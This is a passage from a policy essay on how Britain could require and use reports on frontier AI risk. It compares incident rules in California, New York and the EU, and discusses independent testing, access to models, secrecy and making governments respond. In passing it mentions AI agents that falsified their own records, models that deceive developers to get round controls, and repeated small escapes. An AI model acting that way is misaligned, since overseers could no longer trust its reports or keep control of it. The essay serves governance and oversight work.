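| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| SB 53 (California), large developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
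| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents; documents that officials request | Without undue delay for incidents |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A report on each model's risks and safeguards; serious incidents | By the time the model goes on sale; 2 to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm |

The summaries of internal use required by SB 53 are the most useful to an assessor because they cover models before release. Its incident reports are less useful because they cover loss of control so narrowly. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when this shows a materially higher risk of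 catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued either way about whether agents that falsified their own records fell into this category.

SB 53 has the same computing threshold as S. 2938, so it too would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found three more gaps in both SB 53 and the EU rules. Developers need not report near misses, and irreversible harms get no special treatment. No one adds up related incidents that are each too small to report, so a thousand small escapes by one model could produce no report.

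New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish an annual report. Starting in 2027, California's emergency-services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, with the companies' names removed. An assessor could use both documents, but California's summary will not show whether ten incidents came from ten developers or one.

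The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that do not comply. But the law does not require developers to use outside testers, and the detailed commitments in the code of practice bind only the companies that signed it.

Elsewhere, the law seldom requires whoever writes an assessment to share it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. This matters less for the 46% of provisions that place the duty on a public body, which already has its own results. It is a problem when the provisions apply to companies, because a developer can carry out an excellent assessment, find something alarming and have no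 legal duty to tell anyone who could act on it.

Testing has a similar weakness. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow self-assessment, and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Only four mention tests of whether people can stop or override a system. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) looked at public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A British minister therefore could not fill the gaps by asking other governments, since most do not have the information either.

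### Would compulsion cost Britain its access?

In early December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing of their models. She said MI6 officers were tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. There is a case for independent tests even if companies are honest, because outsiders otherwise need a company's permission to check its claims. METR, for example, could judge the evidence behind Anthropic's finding of low risk only because Anthropic gave it access.

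The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement the next day, according to Nation.Cymru. He argued that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, which come from the United States and China, if it forced their developers to accept tests. He said that having rules with "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. If a developer withdrew from Britain, it would lose one market, but Britain would lose the tools it uses to find flaws in its own systems. Narayan reports that government experts in two pilot projects used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. AISI would also lose access to the developer's models, and a report written without that access would be worse than one based on voluntary access.

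However, the voluntary approach has not made access secure. In June the US government stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, although Britain had imposed no tests. By October ministers needed weeks of talks to keep AISI's access. Companies and the US government can withdraw access for reasons unrelated to British law.

Smith cites the best available figures on how regulation affects model releases, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has binding rules on frontier models and the UK has none, so if those rules explained the whole four-point difference, they would have affected about one release in 25. Data-protection law and language may explain some of it. The figures also cover products on sale, and a company might react more strongly to compulsory tests of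 an unreleased model. They suggest Reynolds is right that rules have drawbacks, but they do not support the idea that developers would leave.

His argument is also much stronger against compulsory testing, which would require a developer to hand over a valuable secret to a foreign government, than against a duty to give the British government copies of whatever the developer already sends to California, New York and Brussels. Sending copies would be almost no extra work, and a company would find it awkward to explain why British officials should know less than officials in those places. Those laws may make some of the material confidential, but a company can usually share its own information.

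Ministers could also set conditions in government contracts. Japan's guidelines on buying generative AI make suppliers complete checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update. As Schwab and colleagues point out, such rules bind only companies that want to sell to the government, but most leading developers do. Whatever method ministers choose, the report should list which developers gave AISI access, to which models and for how long, and which refused. If access shrinks from one report to the next, Parliament will know that the evidence is getting weaker even if the conclusions stay the same.

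### What to keep secret

Suppose AISI finds that an AI agent can take control of a system that British power companies use. Officials could handle the finding in three ways:

- Publish everything, including the name of the system and the flaw. MPs and engineers could check the finding, and so could attackers.
- Publish the sentence with the sensitive words blacked out. Readers would know that something was missing, but might not be able to tell whether the problem was serious.
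- Publish a short plain version, such as "an AI agent took control of one type of system used in the electricity network", and put the details in a classified annex.

The third option, a public report with an annex, is usually best for this kind of finding because the public version still contains the conclusion. Section 1535 of the American defence act allows such an annex. Under new clause 15, in the text published by Westminster Brief, the Intelligence and Security Committee would receive anything left out of the public version as "prejudicial" to national security.

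That wording would need three changes for a report on AI. It covers only national security, so if a developer's test results were secret for commercial reasons, no one in Parliament would see them. It does not require the public report to state that anything is missing. The committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, so its members may need technical advisers to question a finding about how a model behaves.

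The committee also depends on the prime minister, who clears its reports before publication. It sent its report on Russian interference to Downing Street in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. If reports were due every six months, a nine-month delay would mean the next report was due before the previous one was published.

Too much secrecy is also harmful, because people who do not know about a threat are less likely to pay for protection against it. A House of Lords committee concluded in November 2026 that the public "don't have a full picture" of Russian, Chinese and Iranian hostility towards Britain (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

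Most technical secrets also expire. Once the power companies have fixed the flaw, publishing it does little harm and may help others. In each report, officials could therefore state how many findings they had withheld under each subject, and why, and publish those from earlier reports that no longer needed protection. If the count rose from three to 30 with no releases, officials might be using secrecy to avoid embarrassment, or the danger might have grown, and the committee could find out which.

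### Making someone respond

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 shows how a law can make a government respond to a report. At least every five years, the government must give Parliament an assessment of the risks climate change poses to the UK. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body created by the Act, must give its advice at least six months before the assessment is due. The government must then produce a programme with objectives, policies and a timetable. The committee reports on progress every two years, and ministers must respond to the points it raises.

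Governments led by three different prime ministers have kept to the timetable, publishing assessments in January 2012, January 2017 and January 2022. Each programme followed about 18 months after its assessment. That delay is tolerable for rising seas, but if ministers took as long to answer a six-monthly report on AI, three more reports would have arrived by the time they replied. An AI law would need to set a deadline of perhaps two months for the response, which is what governments normally allow themselves for replying to select committees.

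The Act has been much less successful at producing action. In April 2025 the committee did not rate delivery as good for any of the outcomes it assessed. In October 2024 the High Court had rejected a challenge to the latest programme, which suggests that judges will more readily enforce a duty to publish a plan than require the plan to be good. The committee's criticism is still valuable because without it MPs would have had only the government's description of its own progress.

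Unlike Sobel's clause, the Act also lets ministers direct water companies, ports, energy networks and similar bodies to report on how climate change affects them. The government used this power in the first round of reports but made later rounds voluntary.

The American equivalent has appeared much less regularly. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a national climate assessment at least every four years, but the first came out in 2000 and the second in 2009. Environmental groups sued over the delay, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce the overdue work by the end of May 2008. The government did so two days before the deadline. Further assessments followed in 2014, 2018 and 2023.

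An administration can in practice end a report long before anyone can prove that it has broken the law. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract for the staff who coordinated the assessment and dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers writing the next one. By early July the website with the earlier editions had gone offline. Congress had not changed the law, but the next deadline was more than two years away, so there was no missed deadline to challenge in court yet.

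The British committee is harder to dismantle because the Climate Change Act establishes it and sets its duties, whereas an American president could dismiss the people writing the climate assessment by email. Parliament can still repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do so if her party won power. A reporting duty on AI would be safest if the body writing the reports had its own legal existence, a budget covering several reports and some support from both main parties.

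### Reports that nobody reads

Legislatures ask for far more reports than they use. David Fahrenthold of the *Washington Post* found in 2014 that Congress was expecting more than 4,000 that year. Many arrive late. RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risk was about ten months overdue, and there was no penalty. Until December 2022, no law required agencies to put their reports to Congress on a single public website, so outsiders had trouble finding out which were missing. Even published reports can go unread. Doerte Doemeland and James Trevino of the World Bank found in 2014 that nearly a third of the bank's policy reports had never been downloaded. Those reports were not legally required, but required reports can also go unread if they don't interest anyone.

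In 1995, Congress tried to clear the backlog of required reports with a law that ended hundreds of regular ones after a few years unless Congress chose to keep them. Under that law, the requirement for the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy lapsed in May 2000. The Federal Reserve still reported that summer, and Congress restored the requirement in December.

That report survived because people wanted it. The chair of the Federal Reserve presents it to House and Senate committees at televised hearings and answers members' questions, and investors read it closely. Officials facing that audience have good reason to finish on time and check their figures. A report on AI could attract the same attention if legislators questioned the officials who wrote it soon after publication, with the previous report's forecasts in front of them. In Britain, a Commons committee could start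 now, without a new law, by calling the AI minister and AISI's directors to give evidence every six months.
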